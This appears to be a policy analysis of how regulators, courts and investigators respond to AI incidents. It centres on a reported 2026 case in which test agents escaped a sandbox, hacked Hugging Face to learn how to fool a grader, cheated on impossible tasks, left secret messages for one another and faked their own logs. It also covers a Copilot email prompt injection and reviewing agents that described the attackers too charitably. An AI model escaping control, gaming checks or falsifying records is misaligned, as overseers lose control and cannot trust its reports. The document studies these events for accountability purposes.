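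Even an AI disaster with many deaths would not necessarily be recognised as a warning. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development imagine an AI system that causes deaths in intensive-care units at several hospitals. One hospital might first blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public would have lost interest or settled on a different explanation. These campaigners disagree with colleagues who expect a warning shot to rescue them, arguing that people recognise a warning only if they already know what it would mean.

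*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case and describes the reaction to AI's warning signs so far as "a collective shrug". Its examples include models that schemed in laboratory tests, chatbots that reinforced users' delusions, and one chatbot, xAI's Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. The description was too pessimistic about at least one of these examples, since the US inquiry into companion chatbots began in September 2025, a month after the supplement appeared.

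Gwern's argument also proves less than it seems to. If a warning shot is an interpretation, people can try to shape that interpretation, as some did with Sydney. Within weeks, the forum LessWrong had essays titled *Bing Chat Is Blatantly, Aggressively Misaligned* and *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #1* that people who had not been frightened before were now "freaking out". These readers lacked an official with a decision to make and a proposal for that official to adopt.

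When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, European legislators were already considering the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, and they added rules for general-purpose models. Researchers and campaigners who had already prepared arguments about AI risk used the sudden interest to gather thousands of signatures for a pause. Britain held an international summit in November 2023, and several governments set up AI safety institutes. This fits Kingdon's theory, and also Peters and Hogwood's finding that attention can create organisations that remain after it fades. However, ChatGPT's release was a demonstration of ability rather than an incident, and the summit's international declaration was not binding.

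Prepared groups can also attach the wrong lesson to an event. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the emergency response to the September 11, 2001 attacks went reasonably well. Congress nevertheless moved the federal emergency agency into a new department focused on terrorism, which left the country less able to deal with natural disasters. The company's own lobbyists may well be the most prepared group after an AI incident.

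### Does light coverage cause inaction?

The novelty explanation assumes that light coverage keeps officials from responding, but light coverage and official inaction could also have common causes. Journalists may write lightly because nobody was hurt and no authority is involved, and officials may not act for the same reasons. Microsoft's chatbots Tay and Sydney fit both explanations, since each did little direct harm and neither was clearly a particular regulator's responsibility.

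Two cases count against a strong version of the novelty explanation. Critics did accuse Microsoft of negligence over Tay, but no authority responded. The Tesla crash was also a novelty, in that it was unprecedented, yet two federal bodies investigated it. Presenting an incident as unprecedented therefore probably does not have the same effect as presenting it as funny, although the novelty frame as defined here includes both.

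Slight harm alone does not explain why an incident gets no institutional response. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 released little radiation and killed nobody at the time. Still, the US president appointed a commission, and the nuclear regulator changed its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. Nuclear power already had a dedicated regulator, and a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, released 12 days earlier, had given the public a way to interpret the accident. Interpretation may therefore matter most where an institution already exists that can act on it.

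On this evidence, humour in the coverage looks like a secondary cause of inaction. An official who took Tay or Sydney entirely seriously would still have had no injured person and no obvious legal power to act. Blaming the user may matter more. Coverage of all three AI cases did this, saying that Twitter trolls corrupted Tay, that people provoked Sydney with long conversations, and that the Tesla driver failed to watch the road. These claims are each partly true, but they also give officials a reason to leave the manufacturer alone. In the Tesla case, the safety board showed that investigators can fault both the driver and the design.

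Existing studies of AI coverage do not establish whether framing incidents as curiosities makes institutions less likely to respond. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the articles in the AI Incident Database by subject. They found that stories about robots declined sharply after 2018, that self-driving cars remained prominent throughout, and that chatbots and generated images took over much of the coverage from 2023. They did not classify articles by tone, and their data did not include institutional responses. Official action may also partly explain the steady interest in self-driving cars.

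A study of tone could be badly misleading if it did not control for the severity of harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that authorities act on 5 percent of minor incidents and 35 percent of serious ones, regardless of how the press covers them. If 90 percent of the incidents covered as jokes are minor, compared with 30 percent of those covered as wrongs, authorities will act on 8 percent of the first group and 26 percent of the second. Framing would appear to have a large effect even though it had none.

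To avoid this, one group of coders could rate each incident's harm from a plain summary, without seeing any headlines. A second group, who don't know the outcome, would read the articles and record whether each one made fun of the event, whom it blamed, whether it described a victim, and whether it named an authority that could act. They should use only articles from before the first official step, because an investigation makes later coverage more serious. Researchers could then compare incidents with similar harm and a similarly clear regulator. If those covered as wrongs drew more action than those covered as curiosities, framing would probably matter in its own right.

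Changes in the tone of coverage within a single case, such as after a family speaks out, would be even more informative, because the original harm and the law stay the same. Researchers could check whether authorities tend to act soon after such changes, but not in similar cases where nobody speaks out. They would also need to check whether the family brought new evidence or filed a lawsuit, since either could prompt an authority to act regardless of the coverage.

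## Legal authority and reporting thresholds

An official who takes an incident seriously still needs a legal basis for acting on it. Unclear jurisdiction can mean that no public body has authority, or that several do and none leads. Even when a law makes one body responsible, the incident may fall below the reporting threshold, the legal test an event must meet before anyone has to report it to an authority. Creating authority usually takes a new law or a bolder reading of an old one, but agencies can often agree among themselves who leads, and a legislature can lower a threshold without setting up a new agency.

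In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face. The breach made headlines around the world, and officials took it seriously within weeks. Two laws on reporting AI incidents already applied, but the California office that receives such reports concluded that OpenAI had no duty to file one.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a "sandbox", a test environment cut off from the open internet. They got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might be storing the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI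 Law*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

The attack involved about 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) and lasted around two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down several days before OpenAI realised that its own test was the source. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

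The known damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

OpenAI published a technical report with more details on 26 August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also published the results of an outside investigation, whose scope OpenAI had restricted. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. This matters legally because one reporting trigger in California's law depends on deception and requires no injury.

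### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets the developers of the most capable models design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information about the risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this as a way out of a dilemma in which legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore aims first to produce evidence for later policy, including incident reports.

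The duty to report applies to frontier developers, defined as those who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

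Summaries of California's SB 53 often leave out part of its definition of a critical safety incident. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident, any one of which meets the definition. *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), by the law firm DWT, lists three, and KQED mentions only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

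| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. There was no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not. The conduct fits, but the damage was far too small |
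| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| A frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

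OpenAI's agents appear to have done two of these, since they carried out a cyberattack without oversight and escaped their developer's control. But a cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of property and injured nobody would still fall below the harm threshold.

Three of the four kinds therefore support the emergency office's position. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

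### The dispute over deception

Neither of those statements explains why the deception clause did not apply. The faked activity logs look like a deceptive technique and would have made the agents harder for OpenAI to monitor. Whether the breach was reportable therefore depends mostly on the clause's other two conditions.

The law excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The agents had also left the test environment by the time they attacked Hugging Face, so it is debatable whether they were still in an evaluation. OpenAI could reply that hackers ordinarily cover their tracks, so a hacking test with the safety filters off is bound to elicit some deception.

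The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the statute does not specify the baseline for comparison. The baseline could be the risk from earlier models or the developer's own estimate before the incident. The breach arguably qualifies on either basis, because it was one of the first publicly known cases in which frontier models attacked another company on their own. But OpenAI had removed filters that its public products have, and stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people.

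The argument for reporting seems to me at least as strong as the argument against it, but no court is known to have interpreted the clause.

 

Timing may explain part of the office's view, since Snow spoke 16 days before the reports that described the faked logs. But the office held the same position in September, when those reports were public.

The law also leaves the first judgement to the developer. The emergency office must review developers' reports and may review those the public submits through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page. A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million only if the state's attorney general sues. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's first annual summary, which will be anonymised, is not due until 2027. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lack of reports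 means a lack of incidents. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. The shorter deadline doesn't affect events outside the definition, so a similar breach would raise the same dispute in New York. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

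State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach had the governor not vetoed it. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's threshold is lower in some respects. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

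- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act does not require 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and it covers violations of rights, which California's definition omits. But the harm must already have happened, and the Act's list has no equivalent of SB 53's deception clause. An incident in which a model deceived its developer but harmed nobody could therefore be reportable in California and not in the EU.

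The EU's best-known reporting deadlines apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Providers must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then the deadlines have little practical effect, and they would not have applied to OpenAI's internal test even without the postponement.

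Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly fit the definition. Nobody is known to have died or fallen ill, and a platform for sharing models probably isn't critical infrastructure. The breach could count as a violation of fundamental rights if the five datasets contained personal data about people in the EU. It could also count as serious harm to property, depending on how the authorities treat compromised servers and data.

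Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about this one. One obstacle in future cases could be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in Constantin's (2026) coverage of the EU's inquiry, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, argue that the exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. If they are right, the AI Office would have grounds to act on a breach that includes a model already on sale, but might not if an unreleased model caused the breach entirely. The law would then be weakest for the newest and most capable systems, at the stage when developers know least about them.

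In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow EU rules. It also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, so whether OpenAI broke the law remains open.

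### Who acted anyway

The emergency office's decision did not stop other US officials from acting. In a letter on 3 August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests until it showed that it could run them safely. Their announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that the company may have broken. Such a letter is not legally binding, and the group is not known to have gone to court.

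California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further. He announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He already had some leverage over the company. In 2025 he had approved its restructuring in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

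On 16 November Bonta sued. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, among other measures.

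OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

These claims avoid the threshold problem because neither requires a death or a billion dollars in damage. But general laws leave more to argue about, and public nuisance cases can be slow. In 2019, local governments in California settled a public nuisance case against lead paint makers for $305 million, 19 years after the first government sued. Until a court issues an order against OpenAI, the breach stays at level 3 on the scale, a formal investigation.

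Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Republican Josh Hawley asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Democrat Richard Blumenthal sent his own demand for answers. Mission Local wrote at the time that members of Congress had sought key records from OpenAI "to little avail", and no hearing or findings from the Senate inquiry are known. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted reports from the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

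EU officials have used their new powers to request information, but have so far issued no fine or order. The duty to report under Article 55 dates from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin describes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

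Several bodies with overlapping authority acted within four months, which is some evidence against the idea that officials in this position leave a case to each other. Overlap may even have helped, since one office's decision that the breach wasn't its concern did not stop the others from acting. But no single body in the United States is responsible for establishing what happened and publishing a full account, so many bodies could question OpenAI without the public getting a complete answer to any of their questions.

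Criminal law is where authorities come closest to lacking the power to act. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, it would probably have violated the main US computer crime law and faced an indictment or sanctions. But that law generally requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, a prosecutor would struggle to find someone to charge.

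### Two fast responses under existing law

Regulators have acted much faster when an older law fitted an AI incident well. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, announced a ruling that AI-generated voices are artificial under a 1991 law restricting calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

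The FCC could build on an inquiry into AI and robocalls that it had opened the previous November. This fits Cairney and Zahariadis's point that a solution often has to exist before the event that creates demand for it.

The ruling on AI voices played little part in the penalty that followed. In September 2024 the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which would also have been illegal if a human had done the impersonation. The phone company that carried the calls settled for $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

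Italy's data protection authority acted even more quickly on ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023, a fault exposed some users' payment details and the titles of their conversations. Ten days later, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Besides the leak, it objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on people's personal data, that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and that the service did not check users' ages.

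OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after giving users more information and more control over their data. The Italian authority could act alone because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time. Under EU data protection law, a company whose main establishment is in an EU country normally deals with a lead authority there, but each national authority can act on its own against a company with no main establishment in the EU.

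In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then the changes to ChatGPT had been in place for almost three years, so the quick temporary order achieved more than the fine.

### Is clear authority necessary or sufficient?

Institutions can respond to AI incidents without laws written specifically for AI. The FCC used a law on phone calls, Italy used a law on personal data, and California's attorney general used a law on unfair business practices. Binding action requires some legal power, but senators and attorneys general can open inquiries and attract publicity without it.

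Clear authority is not enough either. California's legislature had named a body to receive reports of AI incidents, and its portal was ready, but the definition of a reportable incident gave it a reason not to act. The US road safety regulator had undisputed authority over Tesla's cars, but it closed its investigation of the 2016 crash without ordering a recall.

Authorities seem to respond faster when a law fits the incident well. The FCC and the Italian authority took binding steps within three weeks, while California needed almost four months to file a lawsuit that may take years. The earlier cases were also easier to understand, which limits the comparison. Anyone could hear that the call was fake, and the FCC could punish the false caller ID without examining an AI model. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents and evidence that OpenAI controlled.

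How clear an agency's legal authority is also depends partly on what its officials want to do. Before February 2024 it was uncertain whether the 1991 law covered AI voices, and the FCC settled the question by ruling that it did. California's emergency office also faced an ambiguous clause but read it narrowly. A reluctant agency can cite such ambiguity as a reason not to act, so when officials blame unclear jurisdiction for inaction, the real cause may be something else.

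A reporting threshold is also an odd reason not to respond to an incident that is already public. The threshold determines what a company must tell the government, and by 10 August everyone at the hearing knew about the breach. High thresholds do more damage when nobody outside the company knows about the incident. If the complaint's figures are right, OpenAI had more than 50 other losses of control that it had not made public, and a regulator that relies on the news would not have heard about any of them.

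## Expertise, staff and access to evidence

A regulator that had heard about every one of OpenAI's losses of control would still have needed to find out why they happened. Agencies can fail at this step because they lack expertise, staff or access to evidence, though people usually call all three a lack of expertise.

An agency may have nobody who understands the system. It can open a file and demand records, but its staff won't know which of the thousands of pages matter or what to ask for next, so the case stalls after the evidence arrives. Another agency may employ good specialists who are all busy with other cases, so the incident waits in a queue or never gets a file. A third may have specialists with time to spare but no legal right to the logs, the model or the witnesses. It can still publish a report, but the company decides what the report can cover.

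Lack of expertise and lack of access to evidence also require different remedies. An agency needs both the legal power to demand logs and engineers who can read them, because either one does little without the other.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 is the best-documented AI case in which a public body had the specialists, time and legal access to investigate. On the evening of 18 March, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) heard about the crash the next day and sent specialists in highways, vehicles, human performance and onboard recorders. It also formed a separate group to examine the car's automation, and that group's findings appear in the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

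The U.S. Code allows the board to hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and evidence. *Inspections and autopsies* (2019), a section of the Code, also allows its staff to enter the site of an accident and inspect any related record, process or facility. Uber took part in the investigation as a formal party and supplied detailed data on the whole trip. The company may have cooperated willingly, but it also knew that the board could compel it to.

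The data mattered because the most accessible evidence was misleading. A camera in the car showed Herzberg emerging from darkness about two seconds before the impact, and Tempe's police chief said after watching the footage that the crash would have been hard to avoid. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than it looked in the video. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

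The car's records showed what went wrong in the software. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane when she was walking into the car's path.

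The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second at that point to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and the operator got no alert during the delay. After the delay, the car could not avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, and the design did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer.

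The investigators then looked at the company. Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the video it had of them at work. The operator on this drive had spent about a third of it looking down towards the phone in the centre console. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It issued six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle agencies.

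The board's investigation took 20 months. By then Uber had changed how its software tracked people and how it braked, and had put a second operator back in each car. Uber did not need the board's report to make these changes, but the report let everyone else learn from the failure.

### What outsiders could learn from the Tempe record

The NTSB also published 43 supporting documents, which researchers outside government have used. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 public sources on the crash: 18 documents from the federal investigation, 7 from Uber and 23 press reports. Macrae coded each factor that contributed to the crash, then grouped the codes into patterns that might recur in other AI systems.

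Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in five areas: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to know) and cultural. In "hazard masking", a design hides a danger from the rest of the system, as Uber's software did when it stopped using Herzberg's earlier movements. "Supervisory degradation" covers the loss of the second operator, and "regulatory voids" covers the lack of any required safety review in Arizona or at federal level.

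Few of these patterns are specific to cars. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could also come to depend on a tired person to catch the AI's errors. Macrae later extended the framework to healthcare by interviewing developers, clinicians and regulators. But the framework comes from a single crash, and Macrae calls it provisional.

Even investigators with subpoena powers can miss things that employees will tell a reporter. The press reports among Macrae's sources covered issues that the official investigation had not explored. Journalists who spoke to current and former staff reported that operators felt pressure to drive more miles and that Uber was sometimes slow to act on safety concerns.

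### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The most detailed independent account of the 2026 Hugging Face breach came from three researchers with no legal powers. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, and the third came from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. OpenAI invited them in, and together they agreed on seven questions. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

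Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and a copy of the agents' improvised message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Their main finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for a hacking test worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said they broke in to steal the test's answers, but the agents had worked out how to generate those within hours of finding one another. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

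The researchers also found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, far more than the roughly 700 that joined the attack, and that many had started looking for ways to cheat because their assigned tasks were impossible. They described how agents faked entries in their own transcripts. This is relevant to the deception clause in California's law, although a lawyer could argue that fooling a test scorer is different from subverting a developer's monitoring.

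OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose an 18-day window, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from the last seven days. This window left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. The researchers could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

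| | NTSB on the Tempe crash | METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law, with Uber as a party | OpenAI's consent |
| Who set the questions | The board | The researchers and OpenAI, by agreement |
| The company's safety practices | A central subject | Excluded |
| Control over publication | The board publishes its own findings | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
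| Time from event to report | 20 months | About six weeks |

The last row shows an advantage of the voluntary approach, because public attention moves on quickly. Access also improved. The first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, and when the researchers pointed this out, OpenAI invited them back and gave them far more. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

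But relying on a company's consent, which the NTSB does not need to investigate a crash, affects what investigators feel able to write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some judgement calls on drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the excluded subjects. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* showed the company's monitoring had been inadequate. The report also concludes that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but checking that claim was outside METR and Redwood's agreed scope. The allegation that OpenAI had lost control of agents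 more than 80 times came out only through California's attorney general, who could issue subpoenas.

### What it takes to explain an AI agent's failure

A month before its report came out, METR published a list of what a full investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said outside researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood got most of the transcripts and some of the interviews. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, or search its training data.

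*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a more general list. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three types. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the agent's task, tools and surroundings. "Cognitive errors" are flaws in how the agent handled the situation, such as overlooking an instruction. The term does not imply a human-like mind. Investigators need three kinds of information to tell these causes apart.

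| Information | What it includes | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | The developer, or the business that deployed the agent |
| System documentation and access | Training methods and data, records of recent changes, the exact version and settings, and a way to run the model again | Mainly the developer |
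| Tool information | What each tool let the agent do, what permissions it had, and any errors | The developer or deployer, the user, and public manuals |

News reports include almost none of the evidence needed to explain why an agent failed, so public databases rarely contain enough of it, however many incidents they collect.

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The user didn't have to do anything. Microsoft patched the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders still can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user, or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. A fix for one of these faults might not fix the other, so an authority would need the logs, the model's reasoning and the details of the patch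 to judge whether Microsoft had solved the problem.

The logs may also be gone before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. A regulator that spends two months establishing its jurisdiction could find no logs left to examine.

Even complete logs are harder to trust than the records of a crashed car. In Tempe, investigators could compare the driving system's data with video from separate cameras and data from Volvo's own control modules, and the software could not alter any of them. In the Hugging Face case, about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately faked. The researchers found only small, obvious tests among the fakes, but could not rule out subtler ones. A model's written reasoning also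 does not reliably show how it reached a decision.

The volume of material is another difficulty. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The researchers caught the agents making errors and describing the attackers' behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that the agents had lied. A public investigator would also have to choose between slow reading by people and fast reading by a model that may be unreliable, and the company under investigation may own the best models for the job.

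### How much capacity public bodies have

Expertise and legal power tend to be in different institutions. The figures in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and some will have changed since.

| Body | Staff and money | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year | None of its own; it tests models by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2024 | None of its own; it also works by agreement |
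| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, many of whom work on policy, research or support for industry | Can demand information, with fines available since August 2026 |
| US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | About 770 staff at the start of 2025 and about 555 by the middle of that year | Can demand data and order recalls |

The British institute grew out of a 2023 government taskforce, and it has probably hired more people who can examine a frontier model in technical depth than any other public body. But it is a research organisation, and companies can legally refuse to cooperate with it. Its American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute and got its present name in June 2025, when the administration shifted its emphasis towards standards and national security. The EU AI Office is the only body in the table with both AI specialists and legal powers specific to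 general-purpose models. It also enforces rules for the whole bloc, so a single large investigation could occupy much of its technical staff.

NHTSA has the strongest powers in the table, but it lost more than a quarter of its workforce in about five months. The cuts in February 2025 reportedly included three of the roughly seven people in its office for automated vehicles. One serious crash investigation could delay all the other work of a team that small, even if every remaining member were an expert.

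The computing alone for the Hugging Face investigation would have used about 4 percent of the American institute's $10 million, though the investigation covered a single incident and a deliberately narrow set of questions. Few incidents involve that much data, but a body that had to examine dozens a year would need either a larger budget or free computing from the companies it was investigating.

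### Does a lack of expertise explain inaction?

Several of the quickest official responses came from bodies with little knowledge of AI. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT ten days after the leak, on grounds a privacy lawyer could assess. The US telecoms regulator only needed to know that a voice was artificial. In Arizona, the governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death, about 20 months before the NTSB explained it. The law or common sense let these officials act on what a system had done without knowing why it had failed.

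This matches one prediction of the expertise explanation, that action should be more common when anyone can check the failure. But a lack of expertise can't explain why no authority is known to have acted over Microsoft's chatbots Tay and Sydney, since anyone could read what they had written.

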